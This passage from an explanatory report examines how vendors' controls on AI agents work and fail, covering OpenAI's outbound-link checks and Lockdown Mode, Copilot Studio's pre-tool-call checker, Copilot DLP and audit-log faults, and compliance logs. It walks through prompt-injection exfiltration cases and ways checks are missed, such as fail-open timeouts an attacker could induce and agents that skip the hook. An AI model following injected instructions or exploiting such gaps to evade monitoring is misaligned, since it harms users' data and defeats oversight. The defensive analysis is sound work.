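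Filtering incoming text reduces an agent's usefulness less, but is also less reliable. Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this far less effective against a manipulated agent than monitoring the agent's behaviour. For a vendor-hosted agent, the vendor would have to do most of that monitoring. OpenAI says that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks.

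### OpenAI's restrictions on outgoing requests

A vendor can check a request before it leaves the vendor's servers, but the customer can't. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way to leak data using only unaltered addresses. Radware reported this new flaw on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the first fix, and OpenAI closed it on 16 December.

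OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a broader check. A separate program with no access to users' conversations scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. Before an agent opens a page, OpenAI's software looks for the exact address in that record. If it is there, the agent can open the page automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request. By March the protection also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research.

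OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site may forward a request elsewhere, much as the Teams address did in EchoLeak. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and users might learn to click through the warnings. The exact-address check can still get in the way of legitimate work when a page is too new for the record or available only through a private link. If Deep Research is working unattended, it may have to skip the page or wait for the user. The check also covers only data in the web address and doesn't establish that the page's contents are trustworthy.

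OpenAI's strictest setting is Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for enterprise and some other organisational plans on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. On 4 June OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts and business accounts that customers set up themselves.

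Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, but only by turning off Deep Research. It also turns off Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. With the setting on, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode isn't intended for everyone, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that it makes ChatGPT less useful in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

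The remaining gaps depend partly on the type of account. In centrally managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. If an administrator lets the agent post to a shared channel that an outsider can read, the agent could still leak data there. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to allow such actions only when confident that no attacker could see the result. On personal and self-serve business accounts, a user can turn the mode off for a single chat, so a small company may not be able to enforce it. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

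Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, favours Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules instead of another AI model that an attacker could also mislead. But he also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data. The customer still depends on OpenAI to apply the rules correctly. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI has since closed that gap.

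### Further leaks in 2026

Researchers reported more leaks from OpenAI's servers in 2026. Radware (2026) announced the ZombieAgent flaw on 8 January, after OpenAI had fixed it. On 30 March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden route to the internet from the closed environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through this route. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

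OpenAI's 2025 system card had described the code tool as having no internet access, so customers had reason to think this route was closed too. Disconnecting a mailbox would not have protected files the user uploaded directly. Turning off web browsing probably would not have protected them either, because the data left through the code environment instead of the browser. In September, Check Point Research reported a different leak in ChatGPT, in which a covert channel carried commands between separate accounts.

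## A vendor's approval interface: Microsoft Copilot Studio

OpenAI's safeguards run on its own servers. A customer can choose stricter settings but takes no part in deciding whether a particular request goes out. Microsoft lets customers take part in that decision in Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents with little or no programming. Before an agent uses a tool, the platform can request approval from a service the customer has chosen. This vendor hook covers steps that an edge proxy can't, such as an email sent by the vendor's own mailer.

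The feature entered public preview in September 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). Microsoft calls the service on the customer's side a threat detection system, but it can apply any rule that can be programmed. A customer can build the service itself, buy one from a security company, or use Microsoft's security product, Defender.

### What happens before a tool runs

Microsoft's documentation for developers describes the exchange, which has four steps:

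1. The agent picks a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email.
2. Copilot Studio holds the call and sends a description of it to the checker.
3. The checker replies that the platform should allow or block the call. It can add a numeric code and a short explanation.
4. Copilot Studio runs the tool or skips it. The checker has one second to reply, and by default the tool runs if no reply arrives.

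The description in the second step is detailed, but some of it is optional:

| Subject | Always included | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's message | Recent chat, outputs of earlier tools, the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool |
| Tool | Name, identifier, type and description | The list of inputs it accepts and outputs it returns |
| This call | The proposed inputs | |
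| Origin | The agent, the organisation, and an identifier for the conversation | The user, the event that triggered the agent, and identifiers for the plan and its steps |

A checker therefore needs a rule for requests that lack the optional parts. For example, if the retailer's checker relies on earlier tool outputs to recognise a medical note, it should probably block outside email whenever those outputs are missing.

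Microsoft's announcement of the preview instead describes the platform sending the agent's whole plan to the checker before the agent starts work. The difference matters because an agent may change its plan after reading a hostile email. The developer documentation is more specific and describes a request every time the agent intends to use a tool, so a changed plan would still produce new checks.

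According to the announcement, the customer can't choose which of this data to share, and an outside provider may store it in another region. If the refund agent has read the shopper's doctor's note, the next request to the checker may include the note. The retailer could avoid sharing the note with another company by running the checker itself.

### The email with an extra recipient

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks an agent to email the customer and, when the agent asks which one, names John Doe. The agent uses one tool to look up his address and prepares to send the email with another. It has put the address it found, customer@foobar.com, in the "to" field, but it has also put hacker@evil.com in the blind-copy field, where the main recipient won't see it.

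The checker blocks the call, citing a noncompliant address in the blind-copy field. The example doesn't explain how the address got there, but a prompt injection in a customer record could have added it. The agent's stated reason for using the tool is that the user wants to notify the customer, which is true but doesn't mention the extra recipient. A checker that relied on the stated reason would have let the email through.

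At least two rules would catch this email. The simpler one compares each recipient's domain with an approved list. It needs only the proposed inputs, but it would miss an attacker who had an account at an approved company. The other rule accepts only recipients whose addresses came from the user or from the email field of the customer record. It needs the chat and the earlier tool outputs, and it has to distinguish the record's email field from its free text, where an attacker could have planted an address.

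Some checkers don't use the context they receive. A checker sold by the security company CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and inputs, according to its documentation, Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, so it could apply the first rule but not the second. The product can still log the user's message and the conversation, so a customer may be sharing data that doesn't affect the decision.

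The checker also can't delete the extra recipient from the email, because it can only allow or block the whole call. This can mislead customers who write rules that change data. Pangea explains that if a customer sets CrowdStrike's checker to remove card numbers from tool inputs, the rule only reports what it found and the call goes ahead unchanged. The customer would have to choose "block" to keep the numbers from leaving.

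A block may stop more than the blocked call. According to Microsoft's page for administrators, the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that it blocked the message. This is sensible when someone is attacking the agent, but it doesn't undo earlier steps. Suppose the refund agent has paid a refund and the checker then blocks its update to the case record. The record still shows an open complaint, so an employee or another agent could pay the refund again unless the retailer's refund API prevents a second refund for the same order.

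### What the checker learns too late

The hook requests a decision only before a tool runs. The checker receives a tool's output only if the agent then requests another tool, so it can't check the final tool's output before the agent uses it. Pangea confirms that CrowdStrike's product does not scan outputs on this platform.

Suppose someone pretending to be the scalded shopper asks the refund agent what the file says about the injury. The agent asks to look up the case, and the checker receives the case number and allows the lookup. The agent then repeats the doctor's note in the chat. The checker isn't consulted about that reply because it involves no further tool call.

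The rule against outside email after reading a medical note is easier to enforce. When the agent asks to send the email, the request can include the output of the lookup, so the checker can recognise the note, which an edge proxy could not do.

But the rule can still fail if the shopper sends another message between the lookup and the email. Pangea describes the earlier outputs as those from the current plan, and a new message can lead the agent to make a new plan. The checker might then receive the email request without the note. It could use the conversation identifier to keep its own record of each conversation, but that record would lack any note the checker hadn't received. A safer rule would block outside email for the rest of the conversation once the agent asks to read case notes. This would also stop some legitimate email, because many of those notes will contain nothing medical.

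In January 2026, researchers on Microsoft's Defender team published three scenarios that show where a check can interrupt an attack. In one, a finance agent automatically processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's store of company documents and email the results back. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never obtains the documents.

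In another scenario, an employee hides instructions in a shared document. The agent follows them and opens a confidential file of transactions that the employee isn't allowed to read. Defender blocks the agent only when it tries to email the contents, after it has read the file. This prevents the leak only if Defender checks every way the agent can send data out.

In the third scenario, an attacker asks a public chatbot a series of questions to find out which tools and data it has, and Defender blocks the resulting tool calls. The hook could not stop an answer that the agent gave without using a tool.

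These scenarios come from the team that makes the checker, and they are illustrations with no detection rates. They suggest that the hook covers more than tools. The researchers state that the platform calls Defender before any tool, topic or knowledge action, but the developer documentation mentions only tools. A topic is a prepared piece of conversation, and a knowledge action is a search of the agent's stored documents. A customer whose rules depend on what an agent has read should test whether document searches produce a request.

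### Agents that skip the check

Copilot Studio skips the external check for older agents, which Microsoft calls "classic", according to Microsoft's administrator page. A classic agent follows conversation paths and actions that its author wrote by hand, while in a newer "generative" agent a language model chooses the tools as it runs.

An injected instruction can do less to an agent that follows fixed paths, so the omission is less serious than it sounds. But a customer's rules also guard against other failures. For example, a classic agent could pass a $900 refund to the retailer's API because a shopper typed that number and the author forgot to set a limit. The edge proxy would catch this refund because it checks every call to the API, whichever kind of agent made it, so the retailer should keep the refund limit at the proxy even if it also has the hook.

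Administrators connect a checker to an environment, which is a separate workspace within the customer's account, or to a group of environments. Agents in an unconnected environment run without the check, and an administrator can disconnect the checker with a single setting. So even if Microsoft's software works perfectly, the customer has to keep a list of its environments and control who can change them.

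### When the answer is late

Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what happens after one second without an answer. The original announcement says that the agent assumes approval. The February 2026 version of the administrator page describes a setting for late replies and errors, which lets the agent continue by default but allows the administrator to choose to block instead. But a note further down the same page says that the agent goes ahead if no decision arrives within a second, with no exception for that setting. In June 2026, Microsoft's developer page still described a late answer as permission.

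Microsoft most likely added the setting after the launch and left the older sentences in place. *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents* (Miller, 2025), an analyst's report from November 2025, is consistent with this because it describes the assumed approval and mentions no alternative. According to the July 2026 version of CrowdStrike's documentation, the platform applies whichever setting the administrator chose, including after a timeout. This is good evidence that the block option works, although it doesn't come from Microsoft.

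A customer can test whether the block option covers late answers by connecting a checker that waits two seconds before answering, selecting the option, and asking an agent to use a harmless tool. If the tool runs, the option doesn't cover them. The customer should also test a checker that returns an error, since the platform could handle errors and timeouts differently.

The default matters more for agents that use many tools. If a share *p* of checks takes longer than a second, and an agent makes *n* tool calls in a task, the chance that at least one call goes unchecked is

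1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

assuming that one slow check makes another no more likely. Take a hypothetical 2% of slow checks and a task with 20 tool calls. The result is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.33, so a third of tasks would contain at least one unchecked call. The table gives the same calculation for other hypothetical rates.

| Share of checks over one second | 5 tool calls | 20 tool calls | 50 tool calls |
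|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the figure below 1% for tasks with 20 calls, no more than about one check in 2,000 could be late.

Slow checks are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a checker tends to be slow when it is overloaded or down. At the first rate in the table, if all the slow checks fell within long outages, only about 2% of tasks would be affected, but nearly every call in those tasks would go unchecked. An attacker might prefer outages like these, particularly if they could tell when the checker was down.

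An attacker might also be able to cause the delay. The request to the checker can include the outputs of earlier tools, which may contain text the attacker wrote, such as an email. If the checker uses a language model to read all of it, a long enough email could delay the answer past one second. A customer can prevent this by having the checker apply its fixed rules first and block any request too large to analyse in time.

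With the block option and a 2% rate of slow checks, the third of tasks that would have contained an unchecked call would instead stop partway. A company that switched to blocking without first making its checker faster might soon switch back. Fixed rules, which Errico expects to take under a millisecond, leave almost the whole second for the request to travel. A checker that calls another language model leaves much less time for that.

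### The five AARM requirements

Copilot Studio meets some of the AARM requirements for a vendor hook and misses others. The verdicts in this table are based on the documents, not on tests of the product.

| AARM requirement | What Copilot Studio offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous call before any effect | The platform asks before each tool call by a generative agent and waits up to a second | Met for generative agents if late answers block; not met for classic agents |
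| Five possible decisions | Allow and block | Two of five |
| Sufficient context | Everything on AARM's minimum list, and often the chat and earlier outputs, but the user's identity is optional | Mostly met |
| Exportable receipts | An audit log of each exchange with the checker | Partly met |
| Option to deny on timeout | A setting on the administrator page | Met, if the setting works as described |

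By default, Copilot Studio runs the tool without a decision whenever the checker is slow, so whether a customer can enforce decisions through the synchronous call depends on the error setting.

The short list of decisions is the largest gap. AARM also asks for a way to modify a call, hold it for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives. The one-second limit makes it almost impossible to add the last two to the current exchange, since no manager can read and approve a refund that quickly. To support them, Microsoft would need to add a third answer that makes the platform wait.

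The retailer could partly work around this. When the agent requests a $600 refund, the checker looks for a manager's approval in the retailer's own system. If it finds none, it blocks the call and puts the refund in a queue for a manager. After the manager approves, someone asks the agent to try again, and the checker allows the call. This enforces the rule, but the shopper has to wait for a second attempt because the first can't be paused. Copilot Studio also has its own feature for requesting a person's approval, which Microsoft (2026) recommends for actions such as sharing data outside the organisation. The customer sets this up for an action in advance, whereas under AARM the checker could require approval for one suspicious call and let the rest through.

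Copilot Studio can send context that AARM's minimum doesn't include: the conversation, the outputs of earlier tools and the agent's stated reason. But it doesn't guarantee the user's identity. An agent that starts automatically when an email arrives may have no user to identify, so a rule such as "only managers may approve credit notes" would have to block those requests or rely on what triggered the agent.

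The customer can produce part of a receipt without relying on the vendor's log, because the checker can store every request it receives along with its answer. When the platform includes identifiers for the plan and its steps, they help the customer put the requests in order. But this record lacks the calls that classic agents made, and it may not show what happened after a late answer. It also doesn't show whether the final tool call succeeded, because the platform sends no further request. A full AARM receipt includes the outcome and a digital signature, and Microsoft's documentation doesn't promise either for its own log.

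### Lists set in advance and decisions made for each call

With most vendor controls, by contrast, the customer decides in advance which tools an agent may use, and the platform applies that list. Microsoft advises customers to keep an allowlist of approved MCP servers, turn off the option that permits every tool on a server, and enable only the tools the agent needs. OpenAI's app controls for managed ChatGPT workspaces work the same way.

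A list has no deadline and doesn't depend on a second service. It is also easier to audit than a checker's code. But it can't distinguish between two uses of the same tool. The email with the blind copy shows the difference:

| Control | When someone decides | Effect on the email with the blind copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Before the agent starts | Allows it if the agent may send email at all |
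| Data loss rule that inspects inputs | At each call, by a fixed rule on the vendor's platform | Blocks it if the contents count as sensitive |
| Approval by a person | At each call | Blocks it if the person notices the extra address |
| Customer's own checker | At each call, by the customer's rule | Blocks it if the rule covers recipients and the answer arrives in time |

The data loss rule in the table comes from another Microsoft product, Purview, which can inspect a tool's inputs and block sensitive data from leaving. Purview checks each call, but because the check runs in Microsoft's software, the customer can use only the conditions that Purview supports. By default, HubSpot's Breeze asks a person to approve actions, which suits an agent that sends a few emails a day better than one that sends thousands.

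AWS's agent gateway is closer to the Copilot Studio hook, because it evaluates each call and can count earlier ones. The customer writes the rules, but AWS's software evaluates them. With Copilot Studio, the customer can run the evaluation on its own machines and consult records it would not want to give the vendor, such as its list of managers or the outcome of a fraud check.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* argues that a platform which lets customers install tools should also let them install controls, much as web browsers accept both extensions and content blockers. The technical work is similar, because the platform already has a point at which it hands a call to an outside program. But vendors have a stronger commercial reason to support tools than controls. A buyer comparing agents can ask each vendor whether its platform will wait for the customer's answer on each call,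 which an allowlist alone does not provide for.

### When the vendor changes the control

Customers who use Defender as their checker depend on Microsoft for the rules as well as the platform. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* says that Defender blocks a suspicious call, notifies the user and raises an alert. If the customer hasn't connected Defender to its Microsoft 365 account, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but the alerts don't appear. The security team might then learn of an attack only when employees complain about blocked messages.

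Microsoft is also building Agent 365, a broader product for managing agents from several suppliers. Its protection feature is still in preview. Unlike the Copilot Studio hook, it inspects what tools return as well as what agents ask them to do, according to Microsoft's overview. But its coverage is narrower than the hook's, because it includes only Microsoft's own Work IQ tools and MCP tools that the customer has registered, and agents that rely on other tools are not covered, as Trent writes in an August 2026 guide. By default, it only records suspicious calls, and the customer has to write a custom rule to block them.

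An Agent 365 control also stopped working on a date the vendor set. Microsoft told customers that existing Agent 365 rules set to "block" would stop blocking on 1 July 2026. To keep the protection, an administrator had to recreate the rules under a new menu, which became available that same day. A customer that missed the notice would have lost that protection without changing anything.

The same notice is unclear about Copilot Studio. It lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents among the features that customers would lose on 1 July without an Agent 365 licence, but further down it says that protection through the existing Defender product remains unchanged and that customers don't need to do anything. The notice concerns Defender, and it doesn't say that customers who run their own checker need the new licence. Miller reported in 2025 that such customers did not need a Defender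 licence.

A contract might require notice of changes like these, but the customer would find them sooner with a daily test. The customer could have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action, such as emailing a test address that its rules block, and raise an alarm if the email arrives. The test would also reveal an expired licence, a disconnected environment or a checker that had become too slow.

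### Nadella's emergency brake

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in a post that organisations should treat advanced models as they would an insider who might be compromised. According to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, his central demand is that someone in authority must always be able to pause a model or switch it off partway through a task. He also wrote that organisations should not simply rely on model makers' assurances. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the post announces no product or company policy, so customers can't hold Microsoft to it.

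The Copilot Studio hook could serve as a brake of this kind, although Microsoft presents it as a way to detect threats. Every request identifies the agent, so a customer's checker can keep a list of agents to stop and block all their tool calls. If an authorised employee adds the refund agent to the list, the agent stops at its next tool call. This would also stop the agent from sending email, which revoking its token for the refund API would not do.

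The brake would act only between tool calls, so it could not interrupt a bulk export already running. It would have no effect on a classic agent or on a reply that needs no tool. It could end a task but not pause one, because the checker cannot return a "wait" response.

The default error setting also conflicts with Nadella's advice to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. If the checker goes down while the refund agent is on the stop list, Copilot Studio gets no response and lets the agent use its tools again. An administrator who wants the agent to stay blocked during an outage has to select the block option and test it.

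## When the vendor's policy checks and records fail: Microsoft 365 Copilot

The block option in Copilot Studio, like most settings on a vendor's platform, protects a customer only if the vendor's software enforces it. The vendor's log is also the main evidence of what happened. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak targeted, both the enforcement and the log failed within a year. The log failed first, in 2025, but the enforcement failure is simpler to explain.

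### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can attach a label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes everything with that label from Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule. The writer sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

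On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite their rules against it. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. But as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, sent messages often quote the emails they answer, so Copilot presumably had access to some incoming mail too. By 10 February a fix was reaching customers, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the 24th.

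The fault may be much older than the first report. Microsoft had been rolling out Copilot Chat since September 2025, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* (Knutsson, 2026) says Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many organisations the fault affected. Microsoft classed it as an advisory, which usually means a limited problem.

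In response, a Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The spokesperson said access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

Microsoft is probably right about access, because Copilot works with the permissions of the signed-in employee, and both folders belong to that employee. But the customers' rule was about what Copilot may process, not who may read the emails, so the policies remained intact only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings. If a law firm has promised a client to keep its documents away from AI tools, the firm breaks that promise as soon as Copilot processes an email covered by it, even if only the lawyer who wrote the email reads the summary.

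CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft doesn't train models on Copilot conversations but does store the prompts and responses in encrypted form, along with citations to the information Copilot used. A summary of a confidential email could therefore remain stored after the bug was fixed. Administrators can search these records, so a customer could look for responses that cited labelled messages.

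Some customers also used the rule to guard against prompt injection, because an injection like the one in EchoLeak can't reach email that Copilot can't read. While the rule was failing, an injected instruction could have reached labelled messages in those two folders.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, blames the design more than the bug. The labels, the rules and Copilot all ran on one platform, so one error made every safeguard fail. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells controls that run separately from the AI platform, but the point about enforcement is sound. An edge proxy couldn't have helped, because Microsoft runs both the mailbox and Copilot.

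Customers made the first reports, so Freestone goes too far in claiming that organisations found out only when Microsoft told them. But customers seem to have needed luck to discover the fault. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a publication that specialises in this software, learned of it from a reader's comment. Microsoft had listed the writer's organisation as affected, but the fix had arrived by the time the writer ran the Project Bunny test.

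A daily test, like the one suggested for Copilot Studio, would probably have found the fault within a day. The customer would put a labelled message in each mail folder, including Sent Items, with a different invented word in each message, and ask Copilot about each word.

A test can also fail when nothing is wrong, because a new rule may not have taken effect yet. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports tests in which new rules, including one to stop Copilot from using external email, took a long time to take effect. A customer should therefore not rely on a new rule until it has passed the test.

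### File names missing from the audit log

Knutsson advises customers to check the audit log to find out whether Copilot used labelled emails. Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically for any organisation that has auditing turned on, but the log itself had a fault in 2025.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found the flaw on 4 July 2025 while testing a product feature that reads the log. He describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows that Copilot opened the file on the employee's behalf. When Korman asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, the log didn't show that Copilot had opened it. This worked on any file, including those the employee had never opened through Copilot.

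Copilot does seem to have written a log entry, although Korman calls the log empty. *AI assistant* (heise online) describes an empty entry, and *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes one without the file's name. So an administrator who only counted entries would have found nothing missing.

An employee about to join a competitor could have used this fault to read company files without leaving the usual trace. Honest employees probably caused gaps in the records too, since Korman first found the fault by accident and asking for a summary without a link is not an unusual request.

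Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Korman then asked for a CVE number, which would have put the flaw in the public catalogue that security teams follow. Microsoft refused, first because customers didn't need to install anything and then because it rated the flaw "important" instead of "critical".

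On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers about the fault. They learned of it from Korman's article and the press coverage that followed. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year before Korman.

Customers had to account for this flaw themselves, because a software fix can't restore file names that Copilot never recorded. A hospital that uses the log to show who opened patient records, or a company preparing evidence for a lawsuit, needed to know that entries from before 18 August might be incomplete. Microsoft's argument does make sense for most flaws in a cloud service, since the vendor can repair them without the customer's help.

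Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the fix on 22 August by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it. The entry listed the files Copilot had used. The test covered a single request, so it confirms only that Microsoft had closed the gap Korman reported. The article also describes records of Copilot conversations in the employee's mailbox and a separate programming interface for retrieving them. A customer can check these records too, but Microsoft's software also produces them.

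### What a signature on a record proves

An attestation feed would have the same weakness even if the vendor signed every record. To sign a record, the vendor's software computes a digest, a short string that changes if any character of the record changes, and signs the digest with a private key, much as software signs requests under DPoP.

A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. If Microsoft had signed Copilot's log entries, the ones without file names would have had valid signatures too.

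A signature also can't reveal a record that someone has removed. For that, the vendor can link the records in a chain, so that each digest depends on the one before:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*d*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is record number *i*, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is its digest and *H* is the function that computes digests. If someone deletes record 500, the digest of record 501 no longer matches. The vendor could still recompute every later digest and sign the new chain. To detect this, the customer saves the latest digest at regular intervals, because a rewritten chain would produce a different value.

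Even a perfect chain covers only the records that the vendor's software created. If the refund agent emails a shopper and the software never records it, the next event gets the next number, which leaves no gap in the sequence. The customer needs a second source to test whether the feed is complete.

### Comparing the feed with the proxy's record

The retailer has a second source for calls to its own systems. Suppose its edge proxy recorded 955 calls from the refund agent in one day, and the vendor's feed lists 940. If *M* calls appear in both records, then

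calls only in the proxy's record = 955 − *M*

calls only in the feed = 940 − *M*

The retailer has to match individual calls because the totals don't show how many are missing from each record. If all 940 calls in the feed match a call at the proxy, the retailer has to explain 15 calls that are missing from the feed. If only 930 match, it has to explain 25 that are missing from the feed and ten that are missing from the proxy's record. Matching is easiest if the vendor puts the same identifier in the request and the feed. Otherwise the retailer can use the time, order number and amount.

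Suppose all 940 do match. The remaining 15 might turn out as follows:

| Calls | What the retailer finds | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | They appear in the feed the next morning | Slow delivery | None |
| 4 | Each repeats the key of a call in the feed | Retries that the vendor lists as one call | Check that each shopper got one refund |
| 3 | They came from the vendor's addresses and never appear in the feed | A fault in the vendor's logging | Ask the vendor for its internal records |
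| 2 | They carried a valid token but came from an unknown address | A stolen token | Revoke the token |

The case in the last row may be the best reason to make the comparison. The Drift intruders used real tokens but didn't go through the agent, so even an accurate feed of the agent's actions would not have listed their requests. The stolen data never passed through a proxy, so a Drift customer would have had to compare the feed with Salesforce's log.

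Calls that appear only in the feed can be just as serious. The request may have failed on its way to the retailer, but the agent may also have reached the refund API without going through the proxy, in which case the retailer's limits don't apply.

The retailer should compare the details of the calls as well as their number. Copilot's log had an entry for each conversation but omitted the name of the file, which was the detail customers needed most. A feed could likewise list every refund but give the wrong amounts.

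None of this covers what the agent does inside the vendor's platform. On the same day, the agent might have looked up case notes 1,200 times and sent 310 emails through the vendor's mailer. If the vendor doesn't report these 1,510 actions, the retailer won't learn about them, even if the two records match exactly.

The retailer can test for omissions by causing some of these actions itself. Its staff could pose as shoppers, note every email the agent sends them, and check that each one appears in the feed. If the feed omits a share *q* of actions at random, the chance that *n* test actions all appear is

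(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the feed omits 5% of actions, the retailer needs 59 tests to bring this chance below 5%. If it omits 1%, the retailer needs 299.

But real omissions may not be random. Copilot left the file name out of the record when the user asked for a summary without a link. Thousands of tests with the usual wording would have missed this, so testers should vary their requests and include some that a dishonest employee might try.

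### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers download records of how their staff use Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's Compliance API includes an activity feed that lists events such as logins, new chats and file uploads. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, events appear within a minute and remain available for six years. The feed doesn't include the text of prompts or answers, but Enterprise customers can retrieve it separately in transcripts that also contain an agent's tool calls and their results.

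Until the summer of 2026, these records didn't cover Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, or Claude Code, its coding agent. In July, DataGrail, a privacy software company, still advised in its documentation against using Cowork where an organisation must keep compliance logs. Anthropic then announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that a trial version covered both, and by October it described this coverage as stable.

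Some gaps remain. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its list of common questions, gives the limits as of October 2026:

- The transcripts omit Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, and those that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. They also omit sessions under an agreement that Anthropic keeps no data.
- By default, Anthropic cuts the input of each tool call, and each piece of text in the result, to 10,000 bytes. It also leaves out the model's reasoning, images and PDFs.
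- For an agent on an employee's computer, the transcript contains what Claude received and returned. It doesn't show what happened on the computer.
- If a user deletes a chat, the customer can no longer retrieve its text.
- Anthropic records no activity while the customer has the Compliance API switched off, and it can't recover that activity later. The feed does record who switched it off.

The 10,000-byte limit could hide the cause of an attack. If a prompt injection sits near the end of a long document, the transcript will show what the agent did but not the instruction it followed. Customers can ask Anthropic to raise the limit to about one megabyte.

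Customers can also lose records simply because users delete chats. According to Anthropic's June documentation, customers could retrieve deleted chats, but according to the October version, they can retrieve only a record that the chat existed. A customer that wants evidence against a dishonest employee therefore has to copy chats to its own archive before the employee deletes them.

These records cover people who use Anthropic's own apps. If the retailer's CRM vendor built the refund agent on Claude, the vendor would be Anthropic's customer and the retailer would have no account to query. The Compliance API doesn't provide the text of prompts and answers for software that calls Claude directly, even to the vendor, so the retailer would depend entirely on the vendor's own logging.

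Anthropic also makes no promise that would let a customer prove its copy of the events is complete. It promises to deliver each event at least once, so a customer may receive duplicates and have to remove them. But it provides no total count or checksum (a short value computed from the data) that would reveal a missing record. A customer that requests events too soon after they occur can permanently miss those that arrive late, so Anthropic recommends overlapping the requests or requesting earlier periods again.

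Customers can get some evidence sooner if an administrator sets up Cowork to send events to their own server as they happen. Anthropic sends nothing by default. A copy on the customer's server is safe from later deletion, but Anthropic's software still controls what goes into it. Anthropic's *Compliance API* also mentions "inference hooks", which send a prompt to the customer's security server before the model processes it and let the server refuse it. These are vendor hooks, but they act before the model runs rather than before a tool runs.

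OpenAI's logs for workspace agents, which customers set up within ChatGPT, are somewhat slower. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says the platform writes events to files that nobody can change afterwards, each covering about ten minutes, and that 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. The records of about ten of the retailer's 955 calls could therefore take longer than that to appear. If the retailer made its comparison too soon, it would think those records were missing, so it should wait until the next day.

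The files include events about connectors, triggers and the agent's memory. Many customers receive them through another company's security product, which can lose records too. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* tells these customers to contact that company first if something goes wrong.

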